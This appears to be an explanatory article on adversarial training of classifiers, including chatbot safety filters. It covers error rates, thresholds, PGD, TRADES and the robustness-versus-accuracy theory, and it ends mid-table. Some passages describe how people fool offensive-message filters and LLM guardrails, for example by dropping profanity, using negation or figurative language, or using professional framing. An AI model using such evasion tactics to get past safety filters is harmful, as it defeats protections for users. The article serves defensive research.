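# Adversarially trained classifiers: accuracy on ordinary data, and how to test for rises in false negatives and false positives

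## Error rates, thresholds and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show, files into malware and harmless software, or chatbot replies into dangerous and safe. Ordinary training fits the program to many labelled examples. Adversarial training adds inputs that a person or an algorithm has picked because the classifier gets them wrong. Developers use it when they expect people to try to fool the classifier. However, most inputs in use come from people who are not trying to fool it, and the extra training may make the classifier less accurate on those inputs.

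### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Take a classifier with only two answers. The inputs it exists to catch, such as harmful text, are the positives, and every other input is a negative. The classifier computes a score for each input, often a number between 0 and 1, and its developer picks a threshold. Any input that scores above the threshold gets a flag. Four outcomes are then possible. A flagged positive (a true positive) and an unflagged negative (a true negative) are both correct. An unflagged positive is a false negative, or a miss. A flagged negative is a false positive, or a false alarm. The two kinds of mistake each have a rate:

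$$\text{FNR} = \frac{\text{false negatives}}{\text{all positives}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all negatives}}$$

False negative and false positive rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when positives are rare. The base rate is the share of positives among all inputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested a filter meant to catch story sentences in which a character gets hurt. Their test set had 2,447 positives among 100,033 examples, a base rate of 2.4%.

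Rounded to 100,000 inputs, that is 2,400 positives and 97,600 negatives. A classifier that flags nothing misses every positive but is still 97.6% accurate, because it is right about every negative. Google's machine-learning course gives the same example with a base rate of 1%, where such a classifier is 99% accurate.

This table shows how a working classifier handles the same inputs at different thresholds. The figures are invented, but the row for 0.002 is close to how Ziegler and colleagues ran their filter.

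| Threshold | Positives missed | FNR | Negatives flagged | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flags nothing) | 2,400 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 480 | 20% | 976 | 1% | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 48 | 2% | 9,760 | 10% | 90.2% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 0.08% | 24,400 | 25% | 75.6% |

Accuracy is highest at 0.5, where one harmful input in five gets through. A developer who can tolerate almost no misses would choose 0.002, and would end up with an accuracy 22 points below that of the classifier that does nothing. The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of the two rates. With $b$ for the base rate,

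$$1 - \text{accuracy} = b \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{FPR}.$$

When 2.4% of inputs are harmful ($b = 0.024$), overall accuracy gives the false negative rate (FNR) a weight of 2.4% and the false positive rate (FPR) a weight of 97.6%. If the FNR doubles from 2% to 4% and the FPR stays the same, another 48 harmful inputs get through per 100,000 inputs, but accuracy falls by only about 0.05 of a percentage point. That drop is too small to notice in a headline accuracy figure, so a test for harm to a rare-event classifier has to measure the two rates separately.

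Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never raises the FNR and never lowers the FPR. A developer who lowers it to reduce misses therefore has to accept more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of positives caught, $1 - \text{FNR}$, against the FPR at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between the two, and a good classifier's curve bows above it, catching more positives at the same FPR. Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve, while retraining can move the curve itself. Two classifiers' curves can cross, in which case neither is better at every threshold.

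The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have published their choices for classifiers that block dangerous weapons-related exchanges with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while the FPR stayed under fixed limits, for instance a rise of at most 0.5% on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They also built a two-stage version. The first stage used little computation and had a loose threshold. It sent roughly 10% of traffic to a stricter second stage, which used more computation and made the decision.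 A false positive at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage can tolerate many of them. A later version of the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

### How adversarial training works

The method comes in two main forms, and they differ in where the fooling inputs come from.

In the first, an algorithm makes them by altering ordinary inputs very slightly. Image classifiers are the classic case, because a change too small for a person to see can flip the answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network) that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary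 alter each input first, and count the loss on the altered version. For a training set of $n$ examples, the objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

For each training input $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, adversarial training finds the alteration $\delta_i$, within an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that most increases the classifier's loss. It averages these worst-case losses and chooses the parameters that minimize the average.

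The developer uses the set $\mathcal{S}$ to specify what the adversary may do. For images, this is usually a limit $\epsilon$ on how much each pixel value may change. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, use the common limit of 8/255, which allows a colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 to change by at most 8.

The inner search normally runs by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The algorithm starts at a random point within the limit and works out, for each pixel, which direction would raise the loss. It nudges every pixel a small step $\alpha$ that way, pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit, and repeats:

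$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the step that pulls the image back. The training program then updates the network on the altered image with its original label, and runs a new attack on the updated network for each batch of images.

If the worst-case loss were tiny for every input, no attack inside $\mathcal{S}$ could succeed. This guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the search finds the true worst case. There is no proof that PGD does, but Mądry and colleagues offer some evidence. For individual test images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that other attacks relying on the same gradient information won't do much better.

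Text does not fit this scheme well. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that can reverse its meaning, so the old label may no longer apply. Hence the second form, in which people or language models write new inputs from scratch. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, describe a loop of this kind for a classifier of offensive messages:

1. They trained a first classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.
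2. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the worker considered offensive and the classifier marked as safe. Workers saw the result and could try again.
3. They added the successful messages to the training data, along with ordinary harmless ones, and trained a new classifier.
4. They sent the workers back, now with the job of fooling both the first classifier and the newest one.

Three rounds produced 3,000 adversarial messages, which differed from what people write when simply asked for something offensive. A blind comparison of 100 first-round messages with 100 ordinary offensive ones found profanity in none of the adversarial messages and 13% of the ordinary ones. Negation was more common in the adversarial messages (23% against 12%), as was figurative language (19% against 11%), with insults such as "snakes hiding in the grass" in place of swearing. A classifier trained on such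 data learns from a mixture that no longer resembles its normal traffic, which is one reason to check its performance on that traffic afterwards.

A language model can write the adversarial examples instead of people. In *CHILLGuard* (2026), a generator model writes adversarial examples for a safety classifier for Chinese text, and the researchers retrain the classifier on these and the original data. They then tune the generator, using the correct labels, the classifier's answers and a quality score to judge how difficult each example was. The tuned generator writes another batch for the final classifier. Ziegler and colleagues had contractors write attacks on their injury filter and a language model paraphrase them.

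This second form has no set $\mathcal{S}$, so it can't provide a guarantee, even in principle. The writers find some failures, but nobody knows how many remain. The advantage is that the attacks can be anything a real opponent might type.

### What to measure afterwards

After training, testers can measure a classifier's error on in-distribution data (inputs drawn in the same way as those it receives in ordinary use), on new attacks of the kind used in training, and on kinds of attack not used in training. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

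Papers on image classification usually report the first two as clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy, measured on the same images under a stated attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) includes a network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is 92.1% on unaltered images, 80.4% when an attack can change pixel values by up to 2/255, and 43.5% when it can change them by up to 8/255. Either of the last two figures could be reported as the network's robust accuracy, so it is essential to state the attack.

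Classifiers trained against one attack often remain vulnerable to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a suite of image attacks that classifiers had not met in training and found that existing defences gave little robustness to them. Dinan and colleagues' results show the same gap. They score classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. The classifier trained on first-round attacks scored 71.8 on held-back messages from that round, but 32.1 on third-round messages, which workers had written to beat a later classifier.

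Commercial and open safety filters show a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares accuracy on 1,300 published prompts with accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Accuracy on the new prompts was 57.2 percentage points lower for Qwen3Guard-8B, but only 6.5 points lower for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Prior exposure to the published prompts may explain part of the larger drop. Some of it may also be because the new prompts were harder to classify, since they used professional framing to disguise their purpose, while the published ones were openly harmful.

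Comparing the first two measurements shows whether error on in-distribution data rises when error on the training attacks falls. Software engineers call a deterioration after an update a regression, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to classifiers. Here it means a rise in an error rate from one version to the next, not the statistical method of the same name.

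An error rate can also improve while individual inputs get worse. Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new one does not, and a positive flip if the reverse holds. The negative flip rate is the share of all $N$ test inputs that flip the wrong way:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

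The change in the overall error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Suppose an old filter missed 48 of 2,400 positives and its replacement misses 40, so the FNR falls from 2% to 1.7%. Of those 40 misses, 15 could be inputs that the old filter caught (negative flips), while the new filter catches 23 that the old one missed (positive flips). Angioni and colleagues use malware detection to show why negative flips might matter, since one can be a known piece of malware that the previous version stopped. They would count such flips as a perceived regression even when the average improves. Using "regression" only for a rise in an error rate and "negative flip" for a single input is clearer, because a filter can have many negative flips without its error rates rising.

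The choice of threshold can distort these comparisons. Attackers of a safety filter are mostly trying to get positives past it, so its error on attacks is mainly an FNR, and the easiest way to lower that is to flag more of everything. A retrained filter whose scores have all drifted upwards will look more robust at the old threshold, but it will also raise more false alarms for ordinary users. A fair comparison must first match the two filters' thresholds in some way. It also needs a conventionally trained classifier as a baseline, which published work often omits. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 186 adversarially trained image models, was created because papers on such models routinely report clean and robust accuracy without a figure for a conventionally trained network, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy was lost in gaining robustness.

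Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary data. In a 2025 presentation, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said that no system can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at once. Wang and colleagues call the trade-off "persistent" and report that robust models often lose a notable amount of accuracy on benign inputs. Ziegler and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training doubled the time their contractors needed to fool the injury filter and left its error rates on ordinary story text about the same.

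## Why adversarial training could lower ordinary accuracy

Theorists have proposed several reasons why training on adversarial inputs might lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary ones. They disagree most about whether a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. If none exists for a given task, some loss is unavoidable, however much data the developer collects. Otherwise, any loss comes from too little data, too small a model or a poor training method, and the developer could in principle eliminate it. Nearly all of this theory is about limited pixel changes to images, so only part of it applies to text that people write to fool a filter.

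### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the loss is provable. Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

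The feature $x_1$ agrees with the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Every other feature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. Take $d = 10{,}000$ of these weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, because the noise is about 33 times the size of the signal. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only $x_1$.

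An adversary who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, cannot flip the sign of $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1. But the adversary can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then indicates the wrong label, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops below 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. If the adversary can change each feature by at least $2\eta$, then

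$$\text{standard accuracy} \geq 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy ($\delta$ = 1%) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

The 19% comes from the inputs where $x_1$ and the weak features point to different labels. On ordinary data $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, which is a fifth of that 5%, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the same kind of conflict makes up 95% of inputs, and this time $x_1$ is the one that is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. It still sides with the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is right on at most a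 fifth of 95%, which is 19%. (On the remaining 5%, all the evidence points the wrong way. A classifier that got those right would have to go against unanimous evidence, which would ruin its ordinary accuracy.)

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, adversarial training gives exactly these accuracies, while ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least four percentage points in this task. More data would not help, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

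Do real photographs contain features like these? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the idea a definition and then tested it. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst alteration in the allowed set $\Delta$:

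$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is called a non-robust feature. To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

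In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7% on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from alterations that people can't see. The 63.3% may be slightly inflated, since Gabriel Goh found that a little robust information leaks into the randomly labelled set. The 43.7% is not inflated in this way, because any leak there would lower the score.

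The experiment shows that non-robust features in a standard dataset carry real information about the classes. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these features, and losing that information can lower accuracy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a companion result in which networks trained on images stripped of non-robust features were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. These results don't prove that high accuracy requires non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both robust and perfectly accurate.

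*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the adversary in the toy task does not produce proper adversarial examples, by the paper's definition. After the attack, the 10,000 weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so anyone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would think the other label much more likely. In the paper's example, an input has label +1 but $x_1 = -1$. Once the adversary has shifted the weak features, nothing in the input indicates +1, so it seems odd to count the answer −1 as a failure of robustness.

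### Inputs close to the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approached the problem by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an allowed alteration can change its answer. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every classifier. It does not imply that reducing one of these errors must increase the other.

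Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that accuracy on ordinary data and robustness can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that labels every input positive has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. If this were a safety filter, the more robust classifier would flag every input and have a false positive rate of 100%. However, as in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary can change an input enough to change its correct label.

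The split led to a training method called TRADES, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(X), f(X')\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), Y\big)$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input $X$ with label $Y$. The other term, the robustness term, penalizes the largest difference between the network's output on $X$ and its output on any altered version $X'$ within distance $\epsilon$. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' method compares the output on the altered image with the correct label, and has no separate term for unaltered images. In TRADES, the developer sets the balance between the two terms through the weight $1/\lambda$. The robustness term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled data.

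Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different weights, $1/\lambda$, on robustness. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same change raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. They suggest that this is because classifying the digits is an easier task. The experiment tested one method on two datasets, so it doesn't rule out a method that achieves the same robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

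### Too little data

A developer may also pay for robustness when an accurate and robust classifier exists but the training set is too small to find it.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how large the shortfall can be. In their model, each input has $d$ coordinates. The two classes are centred on opposite vectors $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, whose entries are about 1 in size, and each coordinate has noise of order $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. But if an adversary can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, any learning method given fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples has a robust error close to 50%, no better than guessing. With about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, a classifier built from their simple average achieves low robust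 error.

A classifier built from one example has very noisy weights. On an ordinary input, the errors from thousands of these weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds them up. An adversary can choose the direction of change in each coordinate to match the weights, so that the errors all reinforce each other, which explains the gap. More examples average out the noise in the weights and leave the adversary less to exploit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. This illustrates the growth rate but is not an actual number of images, because the theorem leaves constant factors open.

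The size of the gap also depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values does not. This may be why robustness is fairly easy to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

Schmidt and colleagues' theorems are about robust error and don't predict any loss of ordinary accuracy. But *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled examples to the training data can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, even when the model can represent the true function and that function is perfectly robust.

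The setting is linear regression without noise. The target is an exact weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and when several sets of weights fit the training data, the learner returns the set with the smallest norm. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 5), and the training set holds only the input (0, 0, 1) with target 5. The learner returns (0, 0, 5), which is wrong only in the first weight. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct target, 1, the smallest-norm weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 5). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5.

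Whether this matters depends on how the ordinary inputs vary. If their variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second, adding the one correct example raises the mean squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

Raghunathan and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\Sigma$ describe how ordinary inputs vary, $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly pin down, and $w$ be the part that remains unknown. Then

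$$\text{error before} - \text{error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2 w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The term $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the benefit of the extra examples and is never negative. The term $2 w^\top \Sigma v$ can be negative, and the error rises if it outweighs the benefit. In the example, $v$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $w$ is (0.5, −0.5), so the terms sum to 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75 and the error rises. The extra examples cannot raise the error if ordinary inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training data together cover every direction. The second condition implies that the rise in error should disappear with enough varied data.

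Experiments disagree on how the amount of training data affects the loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found roughly the opposite. With few examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as they added data. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, for a weak enough adversary, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

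If a shortage of data causes the loss, unlabelled data might repair it. A procedure called robust self-training has two steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled ordinary inputs, and run adversarial training on everything together.

The unlabelled inputs show which directions matter in practice, and the standard classifier's labels keep the robust classifier close to the standard one in those directions. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model has no more ordinary error than the standard one and that its robust error is equally low. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already shown on a small curve-fitting problem that the procedure removes most of the increase in ordinary error.

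Real networks get only part of this benefit. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra unlabelled images to raise an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Standard training reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images, and standard self-training reached 96.4% with them. The self-trained network is the fairer comparison because it used the same images, and the adversarially trained network was still 4.6 percentage points less accurate than it on clean data.

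### Altered labels and small models

Two further explanations are simpler. One is that the adversary may change an input so much that its correct label changes, so training with the old label teaches the classifier a wrong answer. Min and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy then persists even with infinite data. The other is that the model may be too small to represent a function that is both accurate and robust, as in an example by Preetum Nakkiran (2019).

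Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that either explains the losses on standard image benchmarks. Researchers limit the pixel changes to ones people don't notice, so a human viewer is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that a classifier can reach the last few points of machine accuracy without brittle features.

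Robustness roughly requires a function that fits the data and changes slowly around every example. The more slowly the function must change, the more parameters it requires, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). Raghunathan and colleagues note that deep networks are large enough to memorize training sets with random labels, but memorizing is easier than fitting the data with such a function.

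In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found that 5% of a pretrained image network's parameters received 67.7% of the training signal during adversarial training. Updating only 3.6% of the parameters gave better robust accuracy than updating all of them. This suggests the network had spare capacity, although the frozen parameters still did most of the image recognition.

### The case that the conflict is avoidable

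Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, make the most direct argument against an inherent trade-off. If images of different classes are always further apart than an adversary can reach, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. They therefore measured these distances in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection.

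| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack limit $\epsilon$ | Distance as a multiple of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Test images are slightly further still from the nearest training image of another class. All the distances exceed $2\epsilon$ after Yang and colleagues exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Their theorem has a short proof. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible image of another, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an adversary moves an image by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the classifier labels every image correctly,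 with or without such an attack.

This lets them answer Tsipras and colleagues. In the toy task, the classes overlap because normal distributions have no outer limit. The theorem also requires an adversary who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class means. Attacks on real images move them by much less than the distance between classes.

The argument has limits, some of which Yang and colleagues state. They measured only samples, so closer pairs may exist in the full distribution. Constructing the ideal classifier also requires every possible image of every class, which no training set contains. The separation condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. Two CIFAR-10 images count as 0.2 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, and photographs of two different dogs presumably differ by more. If nearly all photographs are this far apart, the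 condition would hold even for randomly assigned labels, which nobody could learn to predict. So the theorem shows that the ideal classifier exists when the classes are separated, but not that a learner with a realistic amount of data can find it.

Yang and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a standard one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images correctly, compared with 100% and 93.8% for the standard network. A network that was too small, or that had to give up information it needed, would be expected to struggle on the training images as well. The loss of accuracy was almost entirely on new images, which fits the explanations based on too little data or poor training methods.

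As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, still more than eight points below standard training, and robust accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current methods. Their experiments make that plausible, but they did not produce a method that avoids the loss in clean accuracy.

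In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could cause it to misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while weakening it on all the other images badly damaged robustness. At least some of the usual loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to bring no gain in robustness. They also extend Schmidt and colleagues' model and prove that a number of unlabelled examples of order $\sqrt{d}$ can close the gap between standard and robust learning. In practice, methods of this type usually use modified copies of the training images, which are not the independent samples that the proof assumes.

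In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear model that an attack makes hard examples disproportionately harder. In their experiments, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the hardest training images. They interpret this as memorization. Their results are mostly about robust accuracy, so they support the idea that the training method is at fault but don't show how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

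### Adversarial text written by people

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, the boundary error of Zhang and colleagues and the sample sizes of Schmidt and colleagues all concern attacks that change an existing input by at most $\epsilon$. They do not directly apply when a person writes a new message to fool a filter. Developers can create an artificial limit by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. This sometimes improves ordinary accuracy, but it is different from adding human-written attacks to the training data.

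The separation argument does not apply to text either, because text has no obvious distance measure under which the classes stay apart. The closest equivalent is that if careful readers can reliably label both ordinary and adversarial messages, a classifier that handles both must be possible in principle, and any loss of accuracy comes from the data, model size or training.

The idea of fragile features applies more loosely to filters for offensive messages. Profanity is a useful sign of an offensive message, but an attacker can leave it out, as the writers in Dinan and colleagues' study did. A filter trained on their messages has to learn other signs. It can still use profanity as a sign, because the ordinary offensive messages remain in the training set. In the toy task, attacked inputs look the same as ordinary inputs from the other class, so the classifier cannot classify both correctly.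 A disguised threat doesn't create this conflict if a reader can still recognize it as a threat. However, keeping ordinary examples in the training set does not fully protect accuracy on ordinary data. In image experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, clean accuracy fell even when each training batch included unaltered images.

Of these results, Raghunathan and colleagues' formula for extra examples transfers best. It requires the added examples to have correct labels but doesn't limit how far they are from the original data. Adversarial messages written by people fit this description, since they come from a distribution unlike normal traffic. The formula covers linear regression, not language models, so it can only suggest that adding such messages could raise or lower ordinary accuracy, and that harm is less likely when the ordinary training data are plentiful and varied. The remedy is also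 practical for a filter in use, which receives large amounts of unlabelled text. A developer could keep the retrained filter's outputs on that text close to the old filter's, although the proof that this is harmless does not extend to this case.

Wrong labels are probably a bigger danger for text than for images. An altered image keeps its label because the alteration is too small to see. A writer trying to get past a filter tends to produce borderline messages, and labellers may disagree about them. If labellers mark too many of these messages as harmful, a filter trained on them will learn to flag similar harmless ones, and its false positive rate will rise.

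Tsipras et al. and Schmidt et al. both assume two equally common classes and count all mistakes alike, so their theorems give little guidance on whether to expect more false negatives or more false positives from a filter.

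## The measured cost in image classifiers

Nearly every published image classifier with adversarial training is less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design. The reported drop in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, partly because papers use different ordinary networks for the comparison.

### 186 robust models and their baselines

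The broadest comparison is *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel compiled in July 2026. He took 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists each model's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and attack limit. Three tracks limit how much any single pixel value may change. The fourth limits the overall change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. This limit makes the attack weaker, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an overall change of about 1.7. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and the full ImageNet collection has 1,000 classes.

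For each robust model, Bunzel subtracted an ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy. He used several baselines, some from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and others from published figures for particular architectures. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Track and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
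|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
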